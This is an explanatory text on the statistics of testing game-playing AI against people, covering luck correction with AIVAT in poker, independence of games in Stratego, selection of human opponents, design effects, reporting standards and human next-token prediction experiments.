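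Poker players accept much less evidence. Ganzfried mentions a 15,000-hand challenge match in which Kim beat another specialist by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in Burch and colleagues' experiment, the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) was over 10 big blinds per 100 hands, and Kim's win was well short of statistical significance.

Duplicate deals cancel only part of the luck, because players also bluff at random. They do this so that opponents can't exploit a pattern, but a random bluff may meet a strong hand in one room and a weak one in the other. The method also needs pairs of people in separate rooms, so that nobody learns the cards in advance.

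### How AIVAT subtracts luck

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) to remove more of the luck. The method keeps the actual result of each hand and adds a correction for every event whose probabilities are known.

Suppose the program is waiting for the last card, with a 20% chance of a heart that would complete its hand. If the heart comes, it will go on to win 60 chips, and otherwise it will lose 10. Its true average is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10, or 4 chips, but nobody could guess that from a single hand. Now suppose the researchers have a rough estimate of what each card is worth to the program: 50 chips for a heart and −5 for anything else. Before the card falls, the average of these estimates is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5, or 6. The correction is this average minus the estimate for the card that actually came:

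- if a heart comes, the correction is 6 − 50 = −44, and the corrected result is 60 − 44 = 16;
- if no heart comes, the correction is 6 + 5 = 11, and the corrected result is −10 + 11 = 1.

The corrected results average 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4, the same as before the correction, but the gap between the lucky and unlucky outcomes has narrowed from 70 chips to 15. The average would stay the same even with bad estimates. If the researchers had put the heart at 30 chips and the other cards at 0, the corrected results would be 36 and −4, which still average 4 with the same weights. Bad estimates remove less luck, but they do not favour either side. With perfect estimates, both corrected results would be 4.

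An earlier method, MIVAT, made this correction for cards, and AIVAT extends it to the program's decisions. The researchers can look up how likely the program was to bet, call or fold, so they can treat its choice as another chance event. They can't do this for the human player, because nobody knows how often that person would have bluffed in the same situation.

The researchers can also work out how the hand would have ended with every other pair of cards the program might have held, and average the results. They can do this because the human player couldn't see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way whatever they were. They weight each pair by how likely the program was to hold it and to play it as it did.

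Burch and colleagues proved that AIVAT's corrections always average zero, so the estimate is unbiased and a player can't improve it by playing to suit the method. In their test of no-limit hold'em, correcting for cards alone cut the standard deviation by 18%, also averaging over hidden cards cut it by about 38%, and the full method cut it by 68%. The 68% reduction means that about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker invented for research, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when a program played itself and the estimates were nearly perfect. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the estimates were less accurate and the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

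Better estimates remove more luck from the score, as the thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out, so a strong program is a good source of them. The proof shows that even the program under test can supply the estimates without biasing the score, provided the researchers fix them in advance and know the program's true probabilities. An outsider who wants to check the score needs the estimates, those probabilities and a record of every hand.

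### DeepStack and Libratus

The first important use of AIVAT in games against people was the test of DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. They played 44,852 hands in all. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands by the chip count, with a 95% interval of ±22, and 48.6 by AIVAT, with an interval of ±4. DeepStack had therefore been slightly lucky. Matching AIVAT's precision with the chip count would have taken about thirty times as many hands.

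With errors that small, the researchers could also assess individual players. DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 people who completed their 3,000 hands by a statistically significant margin. The best performer lost an estimated 7 big blinds per 100 hands, but that result was inconclusive. Without AIVAT, most of these individual matches would have been far too short to separate skill from luck.

In January 2017, Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's successor to Claudico, played against four leading specialists, who shared a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 over 120,000 hands, with a significance of 99.98%. This implies a standard error of about 4 and a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 22. The four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days, according to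 *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result per 100 hands, in big blinds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 | 80,000 | −9.2 | just includes zero |
| DeepStack, chip count | 33 | 44,852 | +49.2 | 27 to 71 |
| DeepStack, AIVAT | 33 | 44,852 | +48.6 | 45 to 53 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 | 120,000 | +14.7 | about 7 to 22 |

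Luck is not a plausible explanation for either program's win. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but it faced different opponents, so the margin does not show that it is the stronger program. A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands, and DeepStack's opponents as a group lost about two-thirds of that.

Researchers have since used AIVAT in other tests, including one of the six-player program Pluribus. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes a public service that uses AIVAT when developers test their programs against a strong commercial one. The commercial program had earlier beaten Slumbot, a former computer champion, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Programs can easily play that many hands, so luck correction matters most when the opponents are people.

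### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Stratego has no dice or cards, but good players must randomise how they set up and move their pieces so that opponents can't guess which piece is which. Competent players therefore beat top players more often than they would at chess. This is partly why Sokota and colleagues had Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer play as many as 20 games. They played on the main website for competitive Stratego, at its standard time limits.

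Excluding the 4 draws, Ataraxos won 15 of 16 games. If the two sides were equally strong, all 65,536 possible sequences of wins and losses would be equally likely. Only 17 of them give Ataraxos at least 15 wins, so it would do this well about once in 3,900 such matches (p ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁴). The 95% interval for its share of wins in decisive games runs from about 70% to nearly 100%. The match therefore shows a large advantage, but the size of that advantage is quite uncertain.

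The calculation of this p-value assumes that the games were independent and that the chances were the same in each. Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were far from meeting this condition, because Niemeijer was adapting to the program and people change their strategies from game to game anyway.

Two further results make luck an even less likely explanation. If each game were a coin flip, the program would match its 38–2 record at the 2025 Stratego World Championship less than once in a billion attempts. The team also tested a version for Barrage Stratego, which has 8 pieces a side instead of 40, against three of the four top-ranked players, each of whom had won two world championships in that game. The first three series used only the program's trained network, because another part of the system was still in training. In the fourth, the program also used search, trying out possible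 continuations before each move.

| Opponent | World rank | Version | Won–lost–drawn | Win rate | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | network only | 29–17–4 | 62% | 0.05 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | network only | 36–12–2 | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | network only | 26–21–3 | 55% | 0.28 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | with search | 31–14–5 | 67% | 0.008 |

The four series total 122 wins and 64 losses, and Sokota and colleagues report a p below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, with the same warning as before. The combined result is convincing, but some of the separate ones are not. The third series is what a true win rate of about 55% would be expected to produce over 50 games. The program came out ahead, but an evenly matched program would have done at least as well more than a quarter of the time.

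The paper also says that the version with search did substantially better than the network alone. Against Niemeijer, the improvement was 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so these two series can't establish that search helped. The team had also picked Niemeijer for the fourth series because he had lost the earlier one by the smallest margin. The player with the best result in one round has probably had some good luck and will tend to do worse in the next, even against an unchanged program. But Niemeijer began the fourth series with 50 games' experience of the program's style, which should have helped him.

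### When games are not independent

Dependence between games can make a result look stronger than it is. If a player is tired or ill for a day, all that day's games will lean the same way, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Suppose a match consists of sessions of k games, and the results within a session have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The n games are then worth only about

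n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Twenty games in five sessions of four, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about ten or eleven.

Ataraxos's win would still be statistically significant after a correction of this size. If dependence between games meant that Niemeijer's 16 decisive games counted as only eight independent ones, a comparable score would be seven or eight wins out of eight, with a p of 0.035 or 0.004. AlphaGo's match result was not significant even with all five games counted as independent (p = 0.19).

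Adaptation differs from fatigue. A player who learns during the match changes the chances from one game to the next, but this alone does not make the p-value too small. Ignoring draws, the calculation still holds under the assumption that the program was not the favourite in any game, given everything that had happened before that game. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that Ataraxos was the favourite in at least some of the games. It is weaker evidence that the program would still be the favourite against Niemeijer in a hundredth game, after he had learned more.

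The program can also change during a match. Partway through the Claudico match, the builders removed its very large bets because they thought it was choosing the wrong hands for them. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, those bets had been making money for the program. The 80,000 hands therefore tested two slightly different programs, and the overall margin averages their results.

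*Stopping early* distorts the result when the decision to stop depends on the score. Suppose a program and a human of equal skill are to play up to 20 games without draws. If the organisers test the result once, after the last game, the program needs 15 wins for a significant result, and it will get them by luck 2% of the time. If they instead calculate p after every game and announce a win for the program as soon as p drops below 0.05, they will announce a win that is due to luck about 10% of the time. With no limit on the number of games, they are certain to announce one eventually.

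A shorter match can also appear to give stronger evidence than a longer one. AlphaGo won the match against Lee by taking the first three games, but they played all five games as planned. If they had stopped at 3–0, the simple calculation would have given a p of 0.125, lower than the 0.19 from the full match.

Human players may quit before finishing their matches. In the DeepStack test, the 11 people who finished lost 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands, while the average loss over all hands was 48.6. The 22 who dropped out must therefore have lost about 74 per 100 in the hands they played, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every time. They may have left because they were losing, or they may have been weaker or less careful from the start. Only the top three finishers won prizes, so anyone far behind had little reason to continue. DeepStack wins easily whether one counts everyone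 or only those who finished, but in a closer test that choice could decide the result.

### What would settle a doubt about luck

More games can settle this kind of doubt, provided the organisers decide how many before they start. They should calculate the number from the smallest advantage they want to detect. If AlphaGo's true win rate against Lee was 80%, a 16-game match would have had about an 80% chance of showing that it was the stronger player. The organisers should also say beforehand how they will treat draws and unfinished matches, and report every game. If they want the option of stopping early, they can use a sequential test, which applies a stricter standard at every check of the results to allow for the number of checks.

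When a short match gives a promising but inconclusive result, a new match is better evidence than an extension of the old one, because the decision to extend usually depends on the score so far. In poker and backgammon, the organisers can also publish the full record of play with a luck-adjusted result. If the adjusted result agrees with the raw one and has a much smaller error, as DeepStack's did, luck can account for little of the result. If the adjusted result favours the loser, the winner probably had better cards or dice.

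When one program plays one person, the chance to play more games may disappear before it is clear which is stronger. Kasparov and Deep Blue never played a third match, so nobody knows which of the two was stronger in 1997.

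## Which people the model played

More games between Deep Blue and Kasparov could have shown which was stronger, but not how Deep Blue would do against anyone else. To support a broader claim about typical players or the best ones, organisers need to test the program against a suitable sample of those players. The people available and willing to play are often not a suitable sample.

### Who agrees to play

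A match against a reigning champion is a good test of how a model compares with the best players, provided the champion tries hard. Organisers can hire professionals to test the model against several strong players, but the professionals' effort may depend on how they are paid. In the DeepStack test, where only the top three finishers won prizes, two-thirds of the professionals dropped out.

Long matches also tire people but not programs. Fatigue is especially hard to avoid in poker, where it takes many thousands of hands to outweigh the luck of the cards. Organisers can reduce it by recruiting more people and asking each to play less.

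Volunteers are cheaper than professionals and easier to find in large numbers, but because they choose to take part, they may not represent players in general. Suppose half the players of a game are strong and win 70% of their games against a program, while the other half are weak and win 10%. On average, players would win 40% of their games. But if strong players are three times as likely to volunteer, the volunteers will win 55%, and the program will look weaker than the average player when it is actually stronger. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The bias can also run in the other direction, for instance if good players stay away to protect their reputations.

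Researchers often settle for colleagues as the human players, and sometimes take part themselves. *GoalsEye* (2022) compared a table tennis robot with ten amateurs at returning balls to a target. All ten came from a robotics lab, including two authors of the paper, and only one was an advanced player. They could not warm up, but they had a physical circle on the table to aim at, which the robot did not. The researchers recruited ten other people from a robotics lab for a harder version of the task, again including two authors. Such comparisons are useful for checking progress during development, but they are weak evidence about amateurs in general because nobody knows how a robotics lab's staff compare with other amateurs.

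### Opponents sorted by skill

Google DeepMind took much more care over the opponents for a later table tennis robot, an arm mounted on rails that learned mostly in simulation. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited 59 volunteers from the local area, including a table tennis club, and excluded members of the team itself. A professional coach, who was one of the authors, played each volunteer and rated them beginner, intermediate, advanced or advanced+. The coach may have known some of the club players but did not see the volunteers' questionnaires about their experience, which largely agreed with the ratings. Beginners, for example, had typically played for less than a year, while everyone in the top two groups had played for more than three years and had been coached.

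The researchers then invited 29 of the volunteers, with different skill levels, to play three games each against the robot. None had played against it before.

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | 0% | 34% |
| All 29 | 45% (13 of 29) | 49% |

The overall win rate of 45% depends heavily on which players the researchers invited. With ten more beginners, the robot would presumably have won 23 of 39 matches, or 59%, without playing any better. The results by level are more useful because readers can apply them to other groups. In a club with 50% beginners, 40% intermediate players and 10% advanced players, the robot would probably win about 72% of its matches.

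These results support the researchers' conclusion that the robot plays at the level of an intermediate amateur. The 55% win rate is consistent with six wins in eleven matches, which would give a 95% interval from about 28% to 79%. That imprecision matters less because the results against weaker and stronger players were so one-sided.

The study also suggests that a little practice can matter. The robot won the first game against every beginner and every intermediate player, but some of the intermediate players recovered to win their matches. If each person had played only one game, the robot would have ranked clearly above intermediate level. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect that the players were still getting used to the situation. The paddle was unfamiliar, though all but one had been able to try it against the coach, and several found the robot loud and intimidating. Lack of interest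 probably doesn't explain the early losses, since 26 of the 29 accepted an offer to keep playing afterwards, and at least half of the players stayed for the full five minutes allowed.

The robot's measured level also depends on the rules. The robot could not serve, so in the main study the human player always served, and neither side could score directly from the serve. Five people played under rules that let them win or lose points on their serves. The robot beat the one beginner and lost to the other four. The researchers rated its serve returns at around beginner level, though five matches are few to base a rating on.

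Robots have since played with much stronger people, but in exhibitions. In August 2026, a humanoid robot rallied for 20 exchanges with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the robot played without remote control or a script, although the humanoids at the event relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table. Luo Ping, who leads a University of Hong Kong team, later recalled that Ding had been feeding the robot balls to prolong the rally, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). Luo was still surprised by how well the robot moved, because Ding's shots varied from side to side far more than those in its training.

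The rally is good evidence of progress in movement and control, but not of who would win a match, because Ding was trying to keep the rally going. In the competition, robots played other robots. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that twelve teams took part and that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat Luo's team 2–0 in the final.

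### Whoever is on the ladder

On a ladder, the matchmaker chooses the opponents from whoever is online. Straka and colleagues ran their Generals.io program under two accounts for two months from 8 April 2026, so as to collect games twice as fast, and did not arrange any of the rated games in advance. The program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, 78 of which were against other programs. Its results against people were:

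| Opponent's rating on the site | Games | Won–lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263–67 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198–37 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306–40 | 88.4% |
| All people | 1,069 | 877–192 | 82.0% |

The program was well ahead in every row, and its win rate fell steadily as its opponents got stronger. From this trend, the researchers estimated that it would win about 68% of its games against a player rated 109, the highest rating any of its regular opponents had when playing it. They also estimated that a player would need a rating of about 132 to win half their games against it. This estimate is an extrapolation, because no person on the ladder came close to that rating during the two months.

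Some players on a ladder are more likely than others to meet the program. The program played only 173 accounts, including those of other programs, and 21 people played 736 of the 1,069 games against humans. Mithraaaa played 249 of those games and Kongbai played 130. The results therefore mostly reflect games against a small group of keen, strong players.

These opponents knew the game well and had plenty of chances to get used to the program, which makes its wins over them more impressive. Some may have practised against earlier versions, because one of its two accounts had hosted them during development. The other account was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which doesn't look like a person's name, so regular players could probably guess that they were facing a machine.

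The researchers also reported the program's results against the site's two highest-rated people, including games played after the two months had ended. It beat Mithraaaa 189–67 and shimatetsu 32–18. The second result has a one-sided p-value of 0.032, but it is statistically significant only with the later games included. During the two months the program beat shimatetsu 25–17, which gives a p-value of about 0.14, and it then won seven of eight later games. The researchers clearly identify the later games.

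### Why the chance of an equal runs from 0.3% to 25%

Most people on the ladder never played the program, so the researchers also compared it with them through Elo ratings. They started every player at 1500 and updated the ratings using the results of all 173,776 ranked games, in order. If a player had confirmed owning several accounts, they treated the accounts as one, as with Mithraaaa's three and shimatetsu's two.

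To find out how easily luck could have put the program first, the researchers drew 62 days at random from the 62 days in the record, allowing repeats, and replayed the games from those days. They did this 20,000 times and counted how often another player finished level with the program or ahead of it. The result depended on K, which sets how far a rating moves after each game. This happened in 0.3% of the repetitions with K at 10, 6% with K at 20 and 25% with K at 40.

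The range is so wide mainly because K determines how many games a rating reflects, which is roughly the last 400/K, or 40 games when K is 10 and ten when K is 40. Luck can make a large difference over ten games, and among more than 14,000 rivals, somebody will usually have just had a very good run. The program's rating must therefore exceed that of whichever strong player has been luckiest. When the researchers counted only the 571 rivals who had played at least 100 games, the 25% fell to 11%.

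A low K also has a drawback, because it limits how far a player's rating can rise in a few games. When K is 10, a win adds less than 10 points. The program finished 502 points above the starting rating, so nobody who had played 50 games or fewer could have matched it, however good they were. More than 13,500 of its rivals had played fewer than 50. The 0.3% is therefore the chance that another player's rating would be as high, not the chance that another player is as strong. Most occasional players are probably far weaker than the program, but this calculation could not detect an exception.

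Another rating system, OpenSkill, tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Under its usual assumptions, the chance that one of the 571 more active players was at least as strong as the program was between 0.7% and 2.3%. It rose to between 28% and 35% when the researchers assumed that ratings become less certain while players are inactive. These estimates all depend on how quickly one thinks players' strength changes, so the direct results against the strongest players are better evidence.

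Straka and colleagues include the ladder rank, the wins over the two strongest people, the recalculated ratings and the program's clear advantage in every rating band in what they mean by "superhuman". The word is reasonable for a claim about Generals.io players, who form an active community of several thousand. Being better than every chess player is a considerably higher standard, because chess has drawn many more people for much longer.

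### Three people and 120 games

Human tests are often much smaller. *RuleSmith* is mainly about using language models to make a game fair, but it includes two small studies of human play. In the game, CivMini, an Empire with farmers and soldiers competes against Nomads with faster cavalry on a seven-by-seven grid. The researchers had language models play each other under many versions of the rules until they found a version in which each side won about half the time. They then wanted to know whether those rules were also fair when people played.

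In one study, the three authors mentioned earlier each played 20 games against a smaller model and 20 against a larger one. They played each side equally often, in random order, and did not know which model they were facing.

| Participant | Wins against the smaller model | Wins against the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| P2 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| P3 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
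| Total | 55 of 60 (92%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

The random order was a good precaution for comparing the two models because it spread the players' learning evenly between them, but it does not make the players more typical. They had inside knowledge of the project, played without pay and had only the rulebook for instructions. Most of the models' wins came in each person's first games, before that person had paid attention to how the final scoring worked. The 80% therefore combines results from before and after people had learned the game, and may not be a good estimate for either stage.

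The study was more useful for answering the researchers' question. The Empire won 27 of 60 games against the smaller model and 26 of 60 against the larger one. In the other study, four authors played 60 games among themselves, and the Empire won 32. None of these results differs detectably from an even split, but samples this small could easily miss a moderate advantage for one side.

### The design effect

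The 95% interval of 68% to 88% for the 80% win rate assumes independent games. The correction for games played on the same day also works for games played by the same person. It divides the number of games by what statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of games each person plays and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two games by the same person.

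If everyone has the same true win rate, ρ is 0. With an average win rate of 80%, a ρ of 0.1 means people's true win rates typically differ from the average by about 13 percentage points, a plausible spread for many games.

With 20 games per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The 60 games against the larger model are then worth only about 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 59% and 92%. Other values of ρ give:

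| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 68–88% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 31 | 63–90% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 21 | 59–92% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 9 | 47–95% |

If ρ is 0.1, 200 games from each of three people would give about as much information as 29 independent games, and more games from those people could not raise that above 30.

Three people are also too few to estimate ρ. All three authors won 16 of their 20 games against the larger model, but this agreement is largely a coincidence, because even three equally strong players would get identical scores only about 3% of the time. A common alternative is to treat each person's win rate as a single observation, but this gives an absurd interval of zero width for the larger model and one from 77% to over 100% for the smaller model. The design effect also corrects only for differences within the population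 the players came from, so it doesn't account for differences between the authors and people who have never heard of the game.

A ladder has enough players to estimate ρ roughly. The results of the 21 people who played the Generals.io program at least ten times imply a ρ of about 0.03. Even a ρ this small matters, because some of these people played a very large number of games. When people play different numbers of games, m is an average weighted towards those who played most, and here it is about 83. The design effect is then about 3.5, so the 1,069 games against people provide about as much information as 300 independent ones. The margin of error on the 82% win rate grows from about 2 percentage points to about 4. This hardly affects the conclusion, because 78% would still be a large advantage.

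### What a report should disclose

Readers can make these corrections only if researchers describe the human players. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what AI developers should disclose when they report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Their standard's three items on human baselines (the human scores a model is compared with) also apply to games with little change.

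A report should include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and anything about the recruitment that might bias the sample, such as all the experts coming from one research group. McCaslin and colleagues want specific qualifications because "expert" can mean many things. In a game, a rating or tournament record is usually more informative than "experienced player".

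Another item covers the scores. A report should include people's results, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's. The third item covers the conditions: how much time people had and how much they used, what help was allowed, what reason they had to do well, and any signs that they were not trying. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with the effort developers make to get the best performance out of a model. If people do badly because they are bored or rushed, the human baseline will be too low and the model will look more capable than it is. In the example they wrote to illustrate good practice, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and rate their own effort afterwards.

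A report on games should add some further details:

- the number of games each person played and each person's results, so that readers can estimate how much people differ;
- the results in order, which would show whether people were still improving;
- each person's earlier experience of the game and of the program, including previous versions;
- how many people declined to play or dropped out, and how they were doing when they left;
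- for online tests, how the researchers dealt with other programs and with people who use several accounts.

The standard concerns the quality of reporting, so a study can meet it and still have a poor sample. *RuleSmith* reports who its participants were and gives each one's results, but there were only three of them. Readers can see how small the sample is, which they can't do when a report says only that a model beat "human players".

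### What would settle a doubt about the sample

If a developer claims that a program is better than the best people, readers may wonder whether a stronger player has yet to face it. The developer can address this doubt by inviting the highest-ranked players who were missing from the first test and offering them enough money and time to take it seriously. Few such players remained on the Generals.io ladder, because the program had already played the two highest-rated players many times.

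To make a claim about ordinary players, researchers need a list of the people the claim covers, such as everyone who played on a site in the past year. They can then draw names at random, offer enough money that most people accept, and report how many refused. For claims about adults in general, the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose. If researchers can't draw names at random, they can still sort the volunteers by skill, as D'Ambrosio and colleagues did, and weight the results to match the skill levels in the wider population. This corrects for having too many strong or weak players, but not for other differences between volunteers and everyone else.

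Researchers must also decide how many games each person should play. If ρ is 0.1 and the true win rate is 80%, 18 people playing five games each would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Nine people would have to play 20 games each, twice as many games in total, for the same precision. One game per person would give the most precision for a given number of games, but it would measure only how people do the first time they meet the machine, a weakness the table tennis results illustrate. A few games each from many people, with first games reported separately, would show how newcomers do and how quickly they improve.

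## What a weak model's win over individual people shows

Suppose a model is better than 40% of people at some game, and that it always beats weaker players and always loses to stronger ones. If it plays five volunteers chosen at random, the chance that all five are stronger is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so it beats at least one of them about 92% of the time. It beats a majority about 32% of the time. In those cases, a report that the model beat most of the people it played would be accurate, even though most people are better than the model.

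In general, a model that is better than a share f of people beats at least one of m random volunteers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. With five volunteers, the chances are:

| Share of people the model is better than | Beats at least one | Beats at least three | Beats all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
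| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

A weak model can also win by luck, and the more games it plays, the more likely it is to win at least one. If it has a 20% chance of winning a single game against each of five opponents, it has a 67% chance of beating at least one of them, even if all five are better players.

A win over one random person is still some evidence of strength. Suppose that before the test, the model seemed equally likely to rank anywhere from worst to best among people. In a game without luck, one win raises the chance that it is better than half of all people from 50% to 75%, and the chance that it is better than 90% of them from 10% to 19%. Wins against five random people would raise the chance that it is better than 90% to 47%.

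The reasoning changes when other evidence already shows that the model is weak. If it is better than only about 10% of people, it will beat a single volunteer one time in ten, so one win isn't surprising. But it should beat three or more out of five volunteers less than 1% of the time. That result would be a reason to suspect that the earlier evidence was wrong, that something went wrong in the test, or that the test measures a different ability.

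### Why a weak model might win

There are four common explanations, and researchers can check each of them:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Luck | Fix a larger number of games in advance, and work out how often an equal or weaker player would do as well |
| Weak or unpractised opponents | Test strong and experienced players, and compare each person's early games with later ones |
| An awkward interface | Let people practise with it, put the model under the same restrictions, or look only at cases where the interface makes little difference |
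| A task people are bad at | See whether people who excel at the broader ability also do badly, and whether the task ranks models in the same order as other tests do |

A single result can have more than one explanation. The backgammon program BKG 9.8 beat a world champion partly because it got better dice rolls. The table tennis robot won its first game against every intermediate player, probably in part because they weren't used to it yet.

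If people are bad at the task, the model's win is real and will persist over more games and against better opponents. A pocket calculator beats nearly everyone at multiplication, but nobody concludes that it is a better mathematician. People can make this mistake much more easily with a language model, because the tasks it wins at may look like tests of understanding.

### Guessing the next token

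Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, a task people can also try. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues turned this task into two online games. Their results are a useful test case because the smallest models in the study were weak by ordinary standards. The researchers note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, a model from 2019.

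In the guessing game, a player worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each point the player guessed the most likely next token, then saw the right answer. The 60 players were staff or advisors of the researchers' laboratory, Redwood Research, or members of a Facebook group for paid tasks, and they earned $30 an hour. Together they made 18,530 guesses.

The players were right 29% of the time. The 38 who gave at least 50 answers did about the same, at 30%. On the same data, GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 1/1,400 as many parameters, was more accurate than every player.

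A gap of 27 percentage points over so many guesses is too large to be due to luck. If the guesses were independent, the typical error in the human average would be about a third of a point. Even if they gave only as much information as a tenth as many independent guesses, the error would be only about one point.

The models might also have seen the passages before. The GPT-Neo models and the larger GPT-J trained on the Pile, a huge collection of text that may include some of the same web pages. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on the Pile's training text with their accuracy on text held back from training. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48.1% on the training text and 48.3% on the held-back text, and the larger models' results were just as close. Memorisation is therefore very unlikely to explain the models' lead.

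Practice made no obvious difference either. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each and scored between 26% and 32%. This took them roughly five hours, though elsewhere the paper says one to two. Over 500 guesses, luck typically shifts a score by two percentage points, so all seven may have been equally good. However, overall scores can hide learning, because a player who improved steadily from 26% to 32% would average an unremarkable 29%. Accuracy in each successive hundred guesses would be better evidence of whether players improved.

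Other researchers have found similar human scores on other texts. In a study cited by Shlegeris and colleagues, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people to guess the next word in a podcast transcript. The group's most popular guess was right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people guessed 26% of missing words correctly when they could see the words on both sides.

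### From guesses to probabilities

Accuracy counts only a player's first choice. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, and its training rewards it for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*, which is lower for better predictors. If h(y) is the probability that a predictor gave to the true token y, then

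loss L = average of −log₂ h(y), in bits

perplexity = 2^L

A predictor that gives one true token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has losses of 1 bit and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens a probability of 1/4 each time. Overconfidence can raise the loss sharply, because a true token given a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits to the total.

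Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a news story, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed an easier comparison game. Players saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One came from the original text, and GPT-2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, generated the other. Players estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven options from 1% to 99%.

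One practice round used a local news story from Maggie Valley that broke off after "The marketing director for the". The candidates for the next token were "Prairie" and "Hay". A token may be only part of a word, so "Hay" could be the start of "Haywood", the North Carolina county where Maggie Valley is located.

The 54 participants were paid $15 for 120 rounds. Nineteen of them finished a set of 40 questions and eleven finished a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons.

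### How the estimate works

Each answer gives a ratio. If a player puts the probability of candidate x at p, then x is p/(1 − p) times as likely as y in that player's opinion. Call this ratio r(x, y). Since a player's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, the ratios of every token to the true token y add up to 1/h(y):

1/h(y) = sum over all tokens x of r(x, y)

To use this directly, the researchers would have to ask about 50,000 questions for each token of text. They used *importance sampling* instead, a way to estimate a long sum from a few of its terms. They drew candidates from GPT-2-small, which mostly picks likely tokens, and divided each ratio by the probability g(x) with which the model picked that candidate. Averaged over n draws, this gives

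1/h(y) ≈ (1/n) × sum over the draws of r(x, y)/g(x)

An example with three tokens, A, B and C, shows why this is correct on average. Suppose a player thinks their probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the true token is B. The ratios to B are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so h(B) is 1/4. If the model picks A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% of the time each, the weighted ratios are 2/0.8 = 2.5 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B and for C. Averaged over the model's picks, they come to 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, which is also 4.

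To reduce noise, the researchers also multiplied every term by g(y), so that they estimated g(y)/h(y), which compares the player with the model. Where the two agree closely, most of the terms are near 1. The logarithm of the estimate is the number of extra bits the player loses on that token. To get the human loss, they averaged these extra bits over the 120 passages and added the model's loss, which they could calculate exactly.

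All this depends on players giving their honest opinion of the text, but the design gave them a reason not to. A language model produced the false candidate, so a player could also consider which token a model would be likely to write. A player who thought the model's choices were indistinguishable from real text would answer 50% every time, however well they knew English.

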